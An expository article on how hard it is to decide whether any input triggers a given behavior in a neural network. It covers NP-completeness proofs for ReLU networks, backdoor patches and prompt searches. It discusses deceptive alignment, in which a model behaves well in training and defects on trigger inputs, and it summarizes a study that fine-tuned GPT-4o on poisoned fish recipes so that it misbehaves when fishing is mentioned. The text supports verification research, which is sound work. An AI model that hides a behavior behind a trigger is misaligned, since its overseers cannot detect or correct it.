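# The computational hardness of deciding whether any input triggers a given behavior in a neural network

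## The trigger question and the argument built on it

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts by example. Developers can run a trained network on any input they choose, but they can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs it could receive. Whether some untested input would make it behave badly is a question with a definite answer, but computer scientists have shown that deciding it is NP-complete for standard networks. An algorithm that could do so quickly for every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Some writers on AI safety conclude from such results that no inspection of a model can rule out a dormant bad behavior, one that the model would show on some input but has not shown yet.

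*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a behavior. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Four fifths were harmless, and the rest were for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient. The fine-tuned model gave no malicious answers to stock questions that tend to expose misaligned models, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and it did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. It also gave no objectionable answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip. When the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The researchers knew to try fishing because they had put the fish recipes in the training data, but a customer who had only the finished model and its clean test results would have had little reason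 to mention it.

### The formal question

Write N for the network, X for the set of allowed inputs and N(x) for the network's output on an input x. A *behavior test* B is a rule that takes an input and the output on it, and returns 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it did not. A *trigger* is an allowed input that passes the test, or the part of that input responsible for passing it. The *trigger question* is then:

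> Given N, X and B, does some x in X satisfy B(x, N(x)) = 1?

If the test looks at the output alone, the condition shortens to B(N(x)) = 1.

Most of the complexity results concern *ReLU networks*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers networks with rational weights and conditions written as linear inequalities. Such inequalities can express many conditions. For example, X might be all images in which no pixel differs by more than 2% from a given photograph of a stop sign, and B might return 1 when the network's score for "speed limit" exceeds its score for "stop".

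For a language model, X is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 prompts of twenty tokens. The behavior is also difficult to test, because the model produces scores for possible next tokens and the software then picks among those tokens at random. Finding the probability that a whole answer is malicious itself takes a lot of computation. Formal treatments therefore tend to test something simpler. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an essay that poses almost exactly the trigger question, defines the bad behavior as one output score rising above a threshold.

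A careless choice of X and B makes the answer useless. If X contains every possible string and B catches any rude sentence, the answer is "yes" for practically every language model, since people keep finding prompts that make them misbehave. Nobody knows how to write down a B for "works against its developers", and Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human values do not supply a single fixed target to test against. The hardness result does not depend on the difficulty of defining B, because it holds even when B only compares two numbers.

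Someone worried about triggers may want to *find* one, by producing an x that passes the test; to *decide* the trigger question, yes or no; or to *prove absence*, by giving an argument, which a skeptic can check, that no x in X passes. A failed search does not settle whether a trigger exists. A fast decider, however, could be used to find a trigger quickly. For each possible first token, one asks whether any prompt starting with that token is a trigger, keeps a token for which the answer is yes, and repeats the process for each later position. This takes at most a million questions for twenty-token prompts. The decider does not automatically supply a proof of absence, since its "no" convinces only people who trust it.

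*Verification* means proving that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output, or finding one that does. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and *complete* if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. A program that always answers "don't know" is sound but not complete. Trying all 10^94 prompts one by one would be both.

### Hard to answer, easy to check

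Complexity theory sorts questions by how the effort of answering them grows with their size. The standard example is satisfiability. Take three statements a, b and c, each of which may be true or false, and the formula

(a or b) and (not-a or b) and (not-b or c).

All three brackets are true when b and c are true, which is easy to check without knowing how anyone found that assignment. Adding a fourth bracket, (not-b or not-c), makes the formula unsatisfiable, because the first two brackets force b to be true, the third then forces c to be true, and the fourth forces c to be false. This argument is short, but nobody knows a kind of short argument that works for every unsatisfiable formula, and a list of all the assignments for a formula with a thousand variables has 2^1000 entries.

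The assignment "b and c true" is a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that can be checked quickly. Here "quickly" means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have witnesses that can be checked in polynomial time. coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have such witnesses. Satisfiability is in NP because an assignment that makes the formula true is a witness for "yes".

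The trigger question is in NP for ReLU networks and linear conditions, because a trigger is a witness that can be checked by running the network on it once and applying the test. A real-valued input could have endless decimals, so the formal witness records which units are active, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, recovers an input from that record. The opposite question, whether a network is free of triggers, is in coNP because a trigger is a witness that the answer is "no".

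A *reduction* is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If satisfiability reduces to the trigger question, then any fast method for answering the trigger question also gives a fast method for satisfiability, so the trigger question is at least as hard. A problem is *NP-complete* if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would prove that P equals NP. Most complexity theorists expect that P does not equal NP, but the question is still open.

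All this concerns *worst-case hardness*. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm correctly solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. Most instances may still be easy, and so may all the instances that matter in practice. Wurm allows for this even with a backdoor problem that, as far as anyone knows, lies above NP.

### Why alignment researchers ask

Ordinary software also has bugs that only rare inputs reveal, but a capable AI model might have a reason to hide its flaws. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, describes *deceptive alignment* as the possibility that a system behaves well in training on purpose so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Such a system would watch for clues that training was over. ARC calls the inputs that contain those clues defection triggers,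 and compares them to the triggers of a backdoor, a modification that an attacker makes to a model so that a secret signal changes its behavior. In deceptive alignment, ordinary training produces the flaw instead of an attacker, so the analogy treats the training process as the adversary.

Evan Hubinger had described the same failure in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), where a model performs well throughout training but still acts unacceptably on some input. An obvious remedy is to train an adversary, a second model that searches for such inputs, and to penalize the first model whenever the adversary finds one. Hubinger argues that this may fail because the bad behavior may depend on a condition that is easier to check than to produce. For example, the model might misbehave only after a certain date or, in an extreme case, only when given the prime factors of a number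 that nobody can yet factor.

*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* argues that a model with no bad inputs is, for all practical purposes, not deceptive, but that the input space is far too large to test in full. Testing a broad sample leaves gaps, and penalizing failures in the sample may teach the model to behave badly only on untested inputs. Other researchers describe the task as eliciting "bad contexts", which means finding a string that produces a bad result when the model runs on it. Such a string is easy to check but may be hard to find. Complexity theory is relevant because satisfiability has the same asymmetry.

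### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the skeptical argument runs as follows.

1. A dormant behavior is safe to dismiss only if no allowed input triggers it.
2. Deciding whether any allowed input triggers it is NP-complete.
3. No algorithm can solve NP-complete problems at the scale of real models.
4. Trained networks are not an easy special case.
5. No weaker guarantee is good enough.
6. Inspecting the weights cannot avoid the search.

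Therefore inspection cannot rule out a dormant bad behavior.

This argument combines parts from several authors, some of whom reject other parts of it. Premise 2 is a theorem about ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. The other five premises are claims about safety standards, actual running times and the networks people train.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes furthest by assuming the first premise outright, so that an agent counts as safe only with a proof that it causes no catastrophic harm on any possible input. Yao argues that checking this is coNP-complete (the same hardness as in premise 2, but for the question "is it safe?") and that for powerful AI the check could take longer than the age of the universe.

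Yao also considers the objection that many algorithms with bad worst cases, such as quicksort, run well in practice. Yao replies that capable AI systems are optimizers that seek out edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This reply confuses two kinds of worst case. A search for the worst *input* to a network is a good reason to care about all inputs, which is premise 1, but NP-completeness concerns the worst *network* a verifier could be given. A network that faces a very determined adversary may still be easy to verify, so Yao's reply leaves premise 4 unsupported.

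Yao makes two arguments about weaker guarantees, one from stakes and one from complexity. The first is that a system that makes a thousand decisions a second and fails once in a billion fails about every 11.6 days. The second is a theorem that verification stays coNP-complete when a small error rate is tolerated, provided the tolerance is below the system's smallest possible nonzero error rate. Yao concludes that verification with a tolerance of one in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But complexity seems to have the opposite effect on whether the theorem applies. The more inputs a system has, the smaller its smallest possible nonzero error rate, and the smaller the tolerance must be. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts, so if all prompts count equally, a single bad one gives an error rate below one in a billion. The theorem therefore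 doesn't cover Yao's tolerance for prompts of that length or longer. This doesn't affect the argument from stakes, but that argument is about what society should accept, not what can be computed.

Two other works state the conclusion as a conflict between three properties. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Here "tractable" means running in polynomial time, and "complete" means that every aligned system gets a certificate, a narrower sense than the one above. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contains a similar theorem about highly expressive AI, based partly on undecidability, which means that no algorithm can solve the problem, and partly on a class of problems at least as hard as NP. Agarwal also uses undecidability but concedes that it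 does not apply to deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision. The result that applies to those models is NP-hardness.

Both theorems are about procedures that must work for every system in a broad class, so they do not show that the systems people train are among the hard ones. Großmann cites the same hardness results to argue against the hope of verifying alignment in general, but says explicitly that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* proves worst-case hardness for a network with a single hidden layer. It treats detecting backdoors in networks drawn from a given distribution as a separate problem, and reports a conjecture that this average case is easy. Despite its title, then, the essay gives some reason to doubt premise 4.

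The remaining option is to inspect the weights. Agarwal offers a second barrier to verification, which is meant to hold even if P equals NP. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them while only one is aligned. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 whenever that number exceeds a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. If no test input falls between 0.04 and 0.06, the tests cannot distinguish an aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 from a misaligned one with θ = 0.06. But θ is the classifier's only weight, so a verifier with access to the weights can read it. The barrier limits verifiers that can only test inputs, but it does not rule out verification by inspection, so it cannot establish premise 6.

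ARC has a better argument for that premise. It considers examining a model for deceptive alignment without reference to a particular input to be computationally infeasible under worst-case assumptions, and cites a cryptographic construction by Goldwasser and colleagues that plants a backdoor no efficient algorithm can detect from the weights. Wurm notes that this result neither implies nor follows from the worst-case hardness of the backdoor problem mentioned earlier, the one above NP, because the construction concerns a specially built network and the hardness result concerns the decision problem as a whole. NP-completeness is also a worst-case statement about a decision problem, so the construction does not follow from premise 2 either. ARC leaves the question open, because developers can watch the whole training process, which may give them information that is hidden in the finished weights.

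Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (understanding networks from the inside), is also pessimistic, but for different reasons. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he doubts that present methods or their foreseeable successors can rigorously show that a model contains no machinery for deception, because someone who has understood 99% of a model may have missed it in the rest. His argument rests on the errors and blind spots of existing tools and does not involve NP-completeness. He still wants interpretability to be used as one imperfect safeguard among several.

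## Why deciding whether a trigger exists is NP-complete

The theorem covers ReLU networks with rational weights and linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. Its proof has two parts, membership in NP and NP-hardness.

### Membership: guess the active units, then solve a linear program

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the trigger itself as the witness but puts no limit on the length of the trigger's numbers. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out this gap and fills it with a proof that uses a record of which units are active as the witness instead.

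A unit with weighted sum s and output y is *active* if s is zero or more, and inactive if s is negative. If we are told which units are active, we can describe the network with linear constraints. Each active unit contributes y = s and s ≥ 0, and each inactive unit contributes y = 0 and s ≤ 0. (The two cases overlap at s = 0, but y is 0 either way.) Together with the inequalities for the allowed inputs and the behavior test, these constraints form a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Any solution contains a trigger. Conversely, if the network has a trigger, running the network on it shows which units are active, and the linear program for that set of active units has a solution.

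*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs the larger one. Its three hidden units compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. Suppose the allowed inputs have x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 5, and the behavior we are looking for is an output of at least 4. If we guess that the first two units are active and the third is not, the output simplifies to x1, and the linear program has no solution because x1 would have to be at least 4 and at most 3. If we guess instead that only the second unit is active, the output is x2 and the constraints include x1 ≤ x2 and 4 ≤ x2 ≤ 5. The input x1 = 0, x2 = 4 is a solution, so it is a trigger.

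Many behavior tests use a strict inequality, such as requiring one score to exceed another. In that case, one solves the linear program that maximizes the difference between the scores and checks that the result is positive.

The witness is short because it has one bit per unit. The same argument also limits the length of the trigger. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one that solves a system of equations taken from its constraints. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate of that solution is a ratio of two determinants, and a determinant with k rows of b-bit integers has at most about k(b + log k) bits. So every network that has a trigger has one of polynomial length, and the witness that Katz and colleagues proposed does work.

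A network with k ReLU units has at most 2^k patterns of active and inactive units to try. Sälzer and Lange point out that if k stays below some fixed number, trying them all takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. If every unit just outputs its weighted sum, a single linear program can decide whether a trigger exists. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLU units, each of which can double the number of cases.

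### Hardness: a network that counts satisfied clauses

The second half starts from 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability that is still NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula joins m *clauses* with "and". Each clause joins three *literals* with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to turn any such formula into a network that has a trigger exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

A simple way to encode the formula as a network fails because the inputs can be real numbers other than 0 and 1. The encoding gives each variable an input z, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and gives the variable's negation the value 1 − z. It adds up the three literals in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and adds up the capped sums. If every input is 0 or 1, the total is the number of satisfied clauses. But setting every input to 1/2 gives each clause a sum of 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1, so the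 total is m, the number of clauses, even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

Wurm closes this loophole by changing the literals. For a variable a with input z, the two literals have the values

> T(z) = 2·ReLU(z − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(z − 1) for a,
>
> F(z) = 2·ReLU(1/2 − z) − 2·ReLU(−z) for not-a.

| z | −1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T(z), the value of a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
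| F(z), the value of not-a | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0 and 1 these agree with the ordinary truth values. In between, at most one of the two literals is above zero. At 1/2 both are zero, or false, whereas in the first attempt both were half true.

The rest of the network is much as before. For each clause C, let s be the sum of its three literal values. Two units compute ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is s capped at 1. A single output unit adds up the clause values to give M. The n variables have 2n literals, which need two units each, and the m clauses also need two units each. With the output unit, the network has 4n + 2m + 1 units, not counting the inputs. A computer can write it down in time proportional to the length of the formula.

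If every input is 0 or 1, a satisfied clause has s ≥ 1 and contributes 1 to M, and an unsatisfied clause has s = 0 and contributes 0. M is therefore the number of satisfied clauses.

Any other input can be rounded to a Boolean one by setting each coordinate to 1 if it is above 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. If a clause fails at the rounded input, all three of its literals are false there. If one of them is a, then the original coordinate z is at most 1/2, so T(z) = 0. If one of them is not-a, then z is above 1/2, so F(z) = 0. The clause therefore contributes nothing at the original input either. Each of the remaining clauses contributes at most 1, so M at the original input is at most the number of clauses that hold at the rounded input, and therefore at most M at the rounded input.

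Wurm then adds a final unit that outputs ReLU(M − (m − 1)). If the formula is satisfiable, M reaches m at a satisfying assignment and the final unit outputs 1. If it is unsatisfiable, M never exceeds m − 1 on any real input, so the final unit always outputs 0. If we define the behavior as a final output of at least 1/2, the network has a trigger exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a polynomial-time algorithm for finding whether a trigger exists would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 would also work, so the hardness does not depend on telling two nearly equal outputs apart.

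### The eight-clause example

Three variables, a, b and c, give eight possible clauses that contain each variable once, either plain or negated. Each clause fails at a different one of the eight assignments. For instance, (a or b or c) fails only at the input 000, where all three variables are false. Every assignment therefore makes one clause fail, so at most seven of the eight can hold at once.

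| Input abc | Clause that fails there | M with all 8 clauses | ReLU(M − 7) | M without (a or b or c) | ReLU(M − 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | a or b or c | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 001 | a or b or not-c | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 010 | a or not-b or c | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 011 | a or not-b or not-c | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | not-a or b or c | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 101 | not-a or b or not-c | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 110 | not-a or not-b or c | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
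| 111 | not-a or not-b or not-c | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The network for all eight clauses has 4·3 + 2·8 + 1 = 29 units, plus the final unit. M is 7 at every corner of the cube and, by the rounding argument, at most 7 everywhere else. The final unit, ReLU(M − 7), therefore outputs zero on every input, so the network has no trigger.

Deleting the clause (a or b or c) removes two units and changes the final unit to ReLU(M − 6), because only seven clauses remain. At 000 all seven clauses hold, so the final unit outputs 1 and 000 is a trigger. At each of the other seven corners, one clause still fails and the output is 0.

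When the inputs for the three variables, z_a, z_b and z_c, all lie between 0 and 1, the final output equals ReLU(1 − 2(z_a + z_b + z_c)). At (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), for example, it is 0.4. The output is positive only in a small pyramid at the corner 000, which fills 1/48 of the cube, so a few hundred random tests would almost certainly find it. The odds get worse quickly as variables are added. The output can be positive only if the rounded input satisfies the formula, so if a formula with 100 variables has a single satisfying assignment, a random point in the cube has at most one chance in 2^100, or about 10^30, of producing a nonzero output.

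### The flaw in the first proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to present Reluplex, an algorithm for verifying ReLU networks, and put the NP-completeness proof in an appendix. Their network is essentially the first attempt above, with z and 1 − z for the literals. They knew that it works only for inputs close to 0 or 1, so for each input x they added a gadget, a small piece of network, that computes

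> max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for some very small ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that this forces x to be within ε of 0 or of 1.

The requirement on the gadget's output does not exclude any x from 0 to 1, because every such x gives a result in the permitted range. Sälzer and Lange give the counterexample x = 2ε, where the gadget outputs 0. The reduction therefore fails as written. If all inputs are 1/2, every gadget outputs 0 and every clause has the value 1, so all the conditions hold and the network has a "trigger" for every formula, satisfiable or not.

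Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 and require the result to be zero. The first two terms add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so x must be 0 or 1. The journal version, *Reluplex* (2022), also has a working gadget, but according to Sälzer and Lange it still lacks the bound needed in the membership half. They never doubted the theorem, and the original strategy proves it once their two repairs are made.

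### How simple the network can be

One might hope that the problem becomes easy for sufficiently simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer and a single output are already enough for hardness. Their network computes

> (sum over all variables of |x − 1/2|) − (sum over all clauses of ReLU(1 − s)),

where s is again the sum of the clause's three literals, this time with the simple values x and 1 − x. It needs two hidden units per variable and one per clause. They restrict every input to the range from 0 to 1 and ask whether the output can be exactly n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second sum is zero at such a point only if every clause holds. In the eight-clause example the output is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 at every corner. Without the clause (a or b or c) it rises to 1.5, which is n/2, at 000.

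*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) also proves hardness for one hidden layer and one output, and describes that case as previously open. It does not cite Sälzer and Lange, whose result already covers the case for inputs between 0 and 1. Froese and colleagues ask whether the output can exceed a threshold t, while Sälzer and Lange ask whether it can equal an exact value. The difference matters little because the output never exceeds n/2 on Sälzer and Lange's allowed inputs, so "exactly n/2" and "at least n/2" are equivalent.

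Sälzer and Lange's proof needs inputs between 0 and 1, because otherwise |x − 1/2| could grow without limit. The later proof by Froese and colleagues works for any threshold t and any set of inputs that contains a small ball, whether that set is a tiny neighborhood of one photograph or the whole input space.

The hardness proof starts from a graph problem. Given a graph whose edges have integer weights, possibly negative, can the vertices be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight? The network has one input per vertex and sums weight × |x_i − x_j| over all edges, using two ReLU units for each edge. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups.

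Suppose a triangle has weight 2 between vertices 1 and 2, weight −1 between 1 and 3, and weight −3 between 2 and 3. The split that separates vertex 1 from the others has the total 2 − 1 = 1, so the input (1, 0, 0) has a positive output. For a fractional input such as (0.7, 0.2, 0), the output combines the totals of two splits. The split that separates vertex 3 has the total −4 and is weighted by 0.2, and the split that separates vertex 1 is weighted by 0.5, so the output is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3. The output for any input is a sum of split totals with nonnegative weights, so it can be positive only if some split has a positive total.

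This network has no bias terms, so scaling an input down by some factor scales the output down by the same factor without changing its sign. If any input gives a positive output, so do inputs arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding suitable biases makes the same argument work around any other point and raises the threshold from 0 to t. Restricting the allowed inputs therefore doesn't remove the worst-case hardness, as long as they still include a small ball and the weights are free to vary.

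The 2025 version of *Additive Models Explained* proves in a lemma that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input and one output. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also limit the width. They prove NP-completeness for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer, provided that the number of layers can grow.

The proof encodes a whole truth assignment as one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the valid numbers, where the network's output can move gradually from one value to the other. Binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and a ReLU network cannot reproduce that jump because its output is continuous.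 The network extracts the digits one at a time and checks the clauses as it goes, while a separate part measures how far the input is from a valid encoding. With one unit per layer, the problem is in P because such a network can only compute monotone functions with few linear pieces. When the input can be any number between 0 and 1, the complexity for widths 2 and 3 is still open.

| Proof | Network | Allowed inputs | Behavior |
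|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, after repair | one hidden layer, several outputs | each input between 0 and 1 | every output in its required range |
| Sälzer and Lange | one hidden layer, one output | each input between 0 and 1 | output exactly n/2 |
| Froese and colleagues | one hidden layer, one output | any set that contains a small ball | output above t |
| Wurm | a fixed number of layers, one output | all real inputs | final output at least 1/2 |
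| Bournez and colleagues | many layers of four units, one output | one number between 0 and 1 | output meets a linear condition, such as being zero |

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and constant in the network is −c, 0 or d, for any positive rational numbers c and d. If the conditions on the inputs can link several inputs together, the problem is NP-hard even with only the values −c and c. They conclude that there is unlikely to be a practically relevant class of networks for which the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Their theorems support this for classes defined by the number of layers or the available weight values, but give much less support for classes defined by how the networks were produced, such as by training.

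### Who chooses the weights

Each of these proofs encodes a formula or a graph in the weights of a network. In Wurm's network, each clause unit receives input only from its own three literals, so anyone who looks at the connections can read off the whole formula. They would then understand the network completely, but they would still have to work out whether the formula is satisfiable to know whether the network has a trigger.

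The proofs also depend on the freedom to set every weight. Someone who supplies a finished network and wants to frustrate its inspectors has that freedom. Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit data, not to encode a formula, and the reduction does not establish whether training ever produces weights like those in the proofs. Such carefully chosen weights need not be fragile, since Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian in which the hardness survives random noise on every weight. But that noise is added to a network an adversary has already designed, so the result does not settle what ordinary training produces.

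## How the difficulty changes with the exact question

The proofs so far are about whether some allowed input passes the behavior test. Asking whether a network "has a trigger" can also mean asking whether one patch works on every photograph, or whether an updated model ever differs from the old one. These questions use different patterns of the quantifiers "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀), and the pattern greatly affects how hard a question is to answer.

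### Some input, or none

The original question has the form

> ∃x: B(N(x)) = 1,

and is NP-complete. The claim that the network is free of triggers has the form

> ∀x: B(N(x)) = 0,

and is coNP-complete. An algorithm for one question also answers the other, by swapping "yes" and "no", so the two take equally long to decide.

A trigger serves as a short proof that a network has one, but there may be no short proof that a network has none. If NP and coNP are different classes, as most complexity theorists expect, no system of quickly checkable proofs gives every trigger-free network a proof of polynomial length. Even if a developer had unlimited computing power and could determine the answer for every network, they would then be unable to give a regulator a short proof for some trigger-free networks.

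### One patch that works everywhere

The standard backdoor attack on an image classifier uses a small patch of fixed pixels, which forces a target class whatever the rest of the image shows. Write x[τ] for the input x with the pattern τ written over a fixed set of positions. The question is then

> ∃τ ∀x: N assigns x[τ] to the target class.

Wurm proves that this problem is Σ2P-complete when the values in τ come from a finite alphabet, such as black and white. Σ2P contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that a polynomial-time algorithm can check using a subroutine for NP questions. Here the witness is the patch, and the algorithm uses the subroutine to check whether the network classifies any input carrying the patch outside the target class.

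The hardness proof starts from a two-player version of 3-SAT in which the formula's variables are divided into two groups. The problem is to decide whether the first player can set the first group so that the second player cannot satisfy the formula with the rest, and it is Σ2P-complete. Wurm reuses the clause-counting network and gives it two output scores, the count M and the constant m − 1/2, where m is the number of clauses. The patch covers the first player's variables, and the target class has the constant score. If the first player's choice makes the formula unsatisfiable, M is at most m − 1 on every input with that patch, so the constant score is always higher. If the second player can still satisfy the formula, some input with that patch has M = m, and the patch fails on that input.

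The seven-clause formula from the previous section, which only the assignment 000 satisfies, gives a small example. Let the patch cover the input for a. The constant score is 6.5. The patch a = 1 excludes the only satisfying assignment, so M is at most 6 and the patch works whatever b and c are. The patch a = 0 fails, because b = c = 0 gives M = 7. If we also delete the clause (not-a or b or c), then 100 satisfies the formula too, and neither patch works.

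An ordinary verifier can test one candidate patch per call. A 3-by-3 patch of black and white pixels has only 512 patterns, so 512 calls are enough to test them all. With 256 gray levels, there are about 5 × 10^21 patterns. Wurm's theorem also limits methods that use each image that escapes the target class to choose the next patch. If a polynomial-time method could solve the patch problem with polynomially many verifier calls, the problem would lie in a class called P^NP. Every problem in Σ2P reduces to the patch problem, so all of Σ2P would lie there too. Σ2P is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and coNP and gains one alternation of ∃ and ∀ at each level. If Σ2P lay inside P^NP, every higher level would too, and the hierarchy would collapse. Most complexity theorists expect that it does not collapse, but, like P ≠ NP, this is unproved.

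The second level matters only for some behaviors. If the behavior is bad whenever it occurs, a "no" to the original question answers both questions, because a network with no trigger has no universal patch either. This shortcut doesn't work for a classifier that is supposed to output "speed limit" on some images. That output becomes suspicious when a single patch produces it on every image.

### Patches with in-between values

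Suppose that the patch can contain any real numbers. In Wurm's network, the value 1/2 makes a literal and its negation both false, so the first player gains a third option besides true and false. Take the formula

(a or v) and (not-a or not-v),

where the patch sets a, and v is free. The formula holds when exactly one of the two variables is true. Whatever truth value the first player gives a, the second player can give v the opposite one, so neither a = 0 nor a = 1 works as a patch. But if a = 1/2, the first clause depends entirely on v and the second entirely on not-v. At most one of those literals is above zero, so M never exceeds 1. The constant score is 1.5, and the patch a = 1/2 forces the target class for every v.

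The network therefore has a patch even though the first player has no winning move, so the reduction fails. Wurm gives an even smaller counterexample, with one variable and one clause. The continuous problem is still in Σ2P, but nobody has shown whether it is Σ2P-hard.

Some backdoor detectors reconstruct triggers by adjusting pixel values continuously, and they are known to sometimes report patches that nobody planted. Wurm suggests that this may happen because the detectors use values that no real trigger can take. This explanation is doubtful for ordinary photographs, because an 8-bit pixel can have the value 127/255, which is close enough to 1/2 to work in the example above. The theorem still holds for such pixels, since a steeper version of the network can treat every gray level as clearly true or clearly false. The explanation fits language models better, because a search over continuous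 vectors can end up between the vectors that represent actual tokens.

### Comparing networks and changing their weights

Two networks are equivalent if

> ∀x: N₁(x) = N₂(x).

Deciding whether two networks are equivalent is coNP-complete, and an input on which they differ is a witness for "no". Wurm proves hardness by comparing the network for a formula with one that always outputs zero. The two networks are equivalent for the eight-clause formula but differ near the corner 000 for the seven-clause formula. An equivalence check could show that a compressed copy of a trusted model behaves exactly like the original. It is less useful after fine-tuning, which usually changes at least some outputs slightly, so the answer would usually be "no" whether or not the new model is dangerous.

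A related problem is deciding whether one part of the input ever affects the output. Hubinger's model that misbehaves after a certain date must use some clue to the date. If a network receives the date as a separate input, one can run two copies of it on inputs that differ only in the date and check whether their outputs ever differ. Wurm shows that this problem, called non-interference, is also coNP-complete. Wurm also warns that a trained network will usually fail the exact test by a tiny, harmless margin. Allowing differences of up to some δ avoids this, and the problem stays in coNP because a single pair of inputs is still enough to prove a violation.

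Hardware faults and further training change a network's weights slightly, so one can also ask whether a small change θ to the weights and an input x together produce the behavior. This question has only ∃ quantifiers, like the original, but it appears to be harder. The network multiplies weights by values that depend on the input, so when both are unknown, the constraints become polynomial instead of linear. Wurm proves that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks whose units just output their weighted sums, for which the original trigger question and equivalence are both easy. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in the convolutional networks used for images. The case where every weight appears once is open.

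### Prompts and answers of limited length

The membership half of the theorem is simpler for language models than for networks with real-valued inputs. A prompt is a finite string of tokens, the context window limits its length, and the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The witness is the prompt. Checking it takes one run of the model if the behavior concerns the scores for the next token, or one run for each token of the answer if it concerns a whole answer of limited length. Even a prompt of a million tokens is small compared with a model with a hundred billion weights, so it counts as a short witness.

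The matching hardness result comes from research on prompt engineering. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study transformers that generate text one token at a time, as most language models do. They ask whether some prompt, placed before a given query, makes the transformer return a given answer. This is the trigger question when the given answer is harmful. They prove that the problem is NP-complete for prompts of polynomial length, even for a single query and answer, when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The proof constructs a special transformer from a 3-SAT formula, so, like the ReLU proofs, it doesn't show how hard the problem is for trained models.

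If the software picks tokens at random instead, the problem stays in NP as long as the behavior is one exact answer. The probability of that answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the model computes anyway. Yu and colleagues use the negative logarithm of this probability, so with a limit of about 0.69, the question is whether some prompt produces the answer at least half the time. "Any malicious answer" is harder to test for, because that requires adding up the probabilities of all malicious answers, and there are usually far too many to list.

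### Rounding and smooth functions

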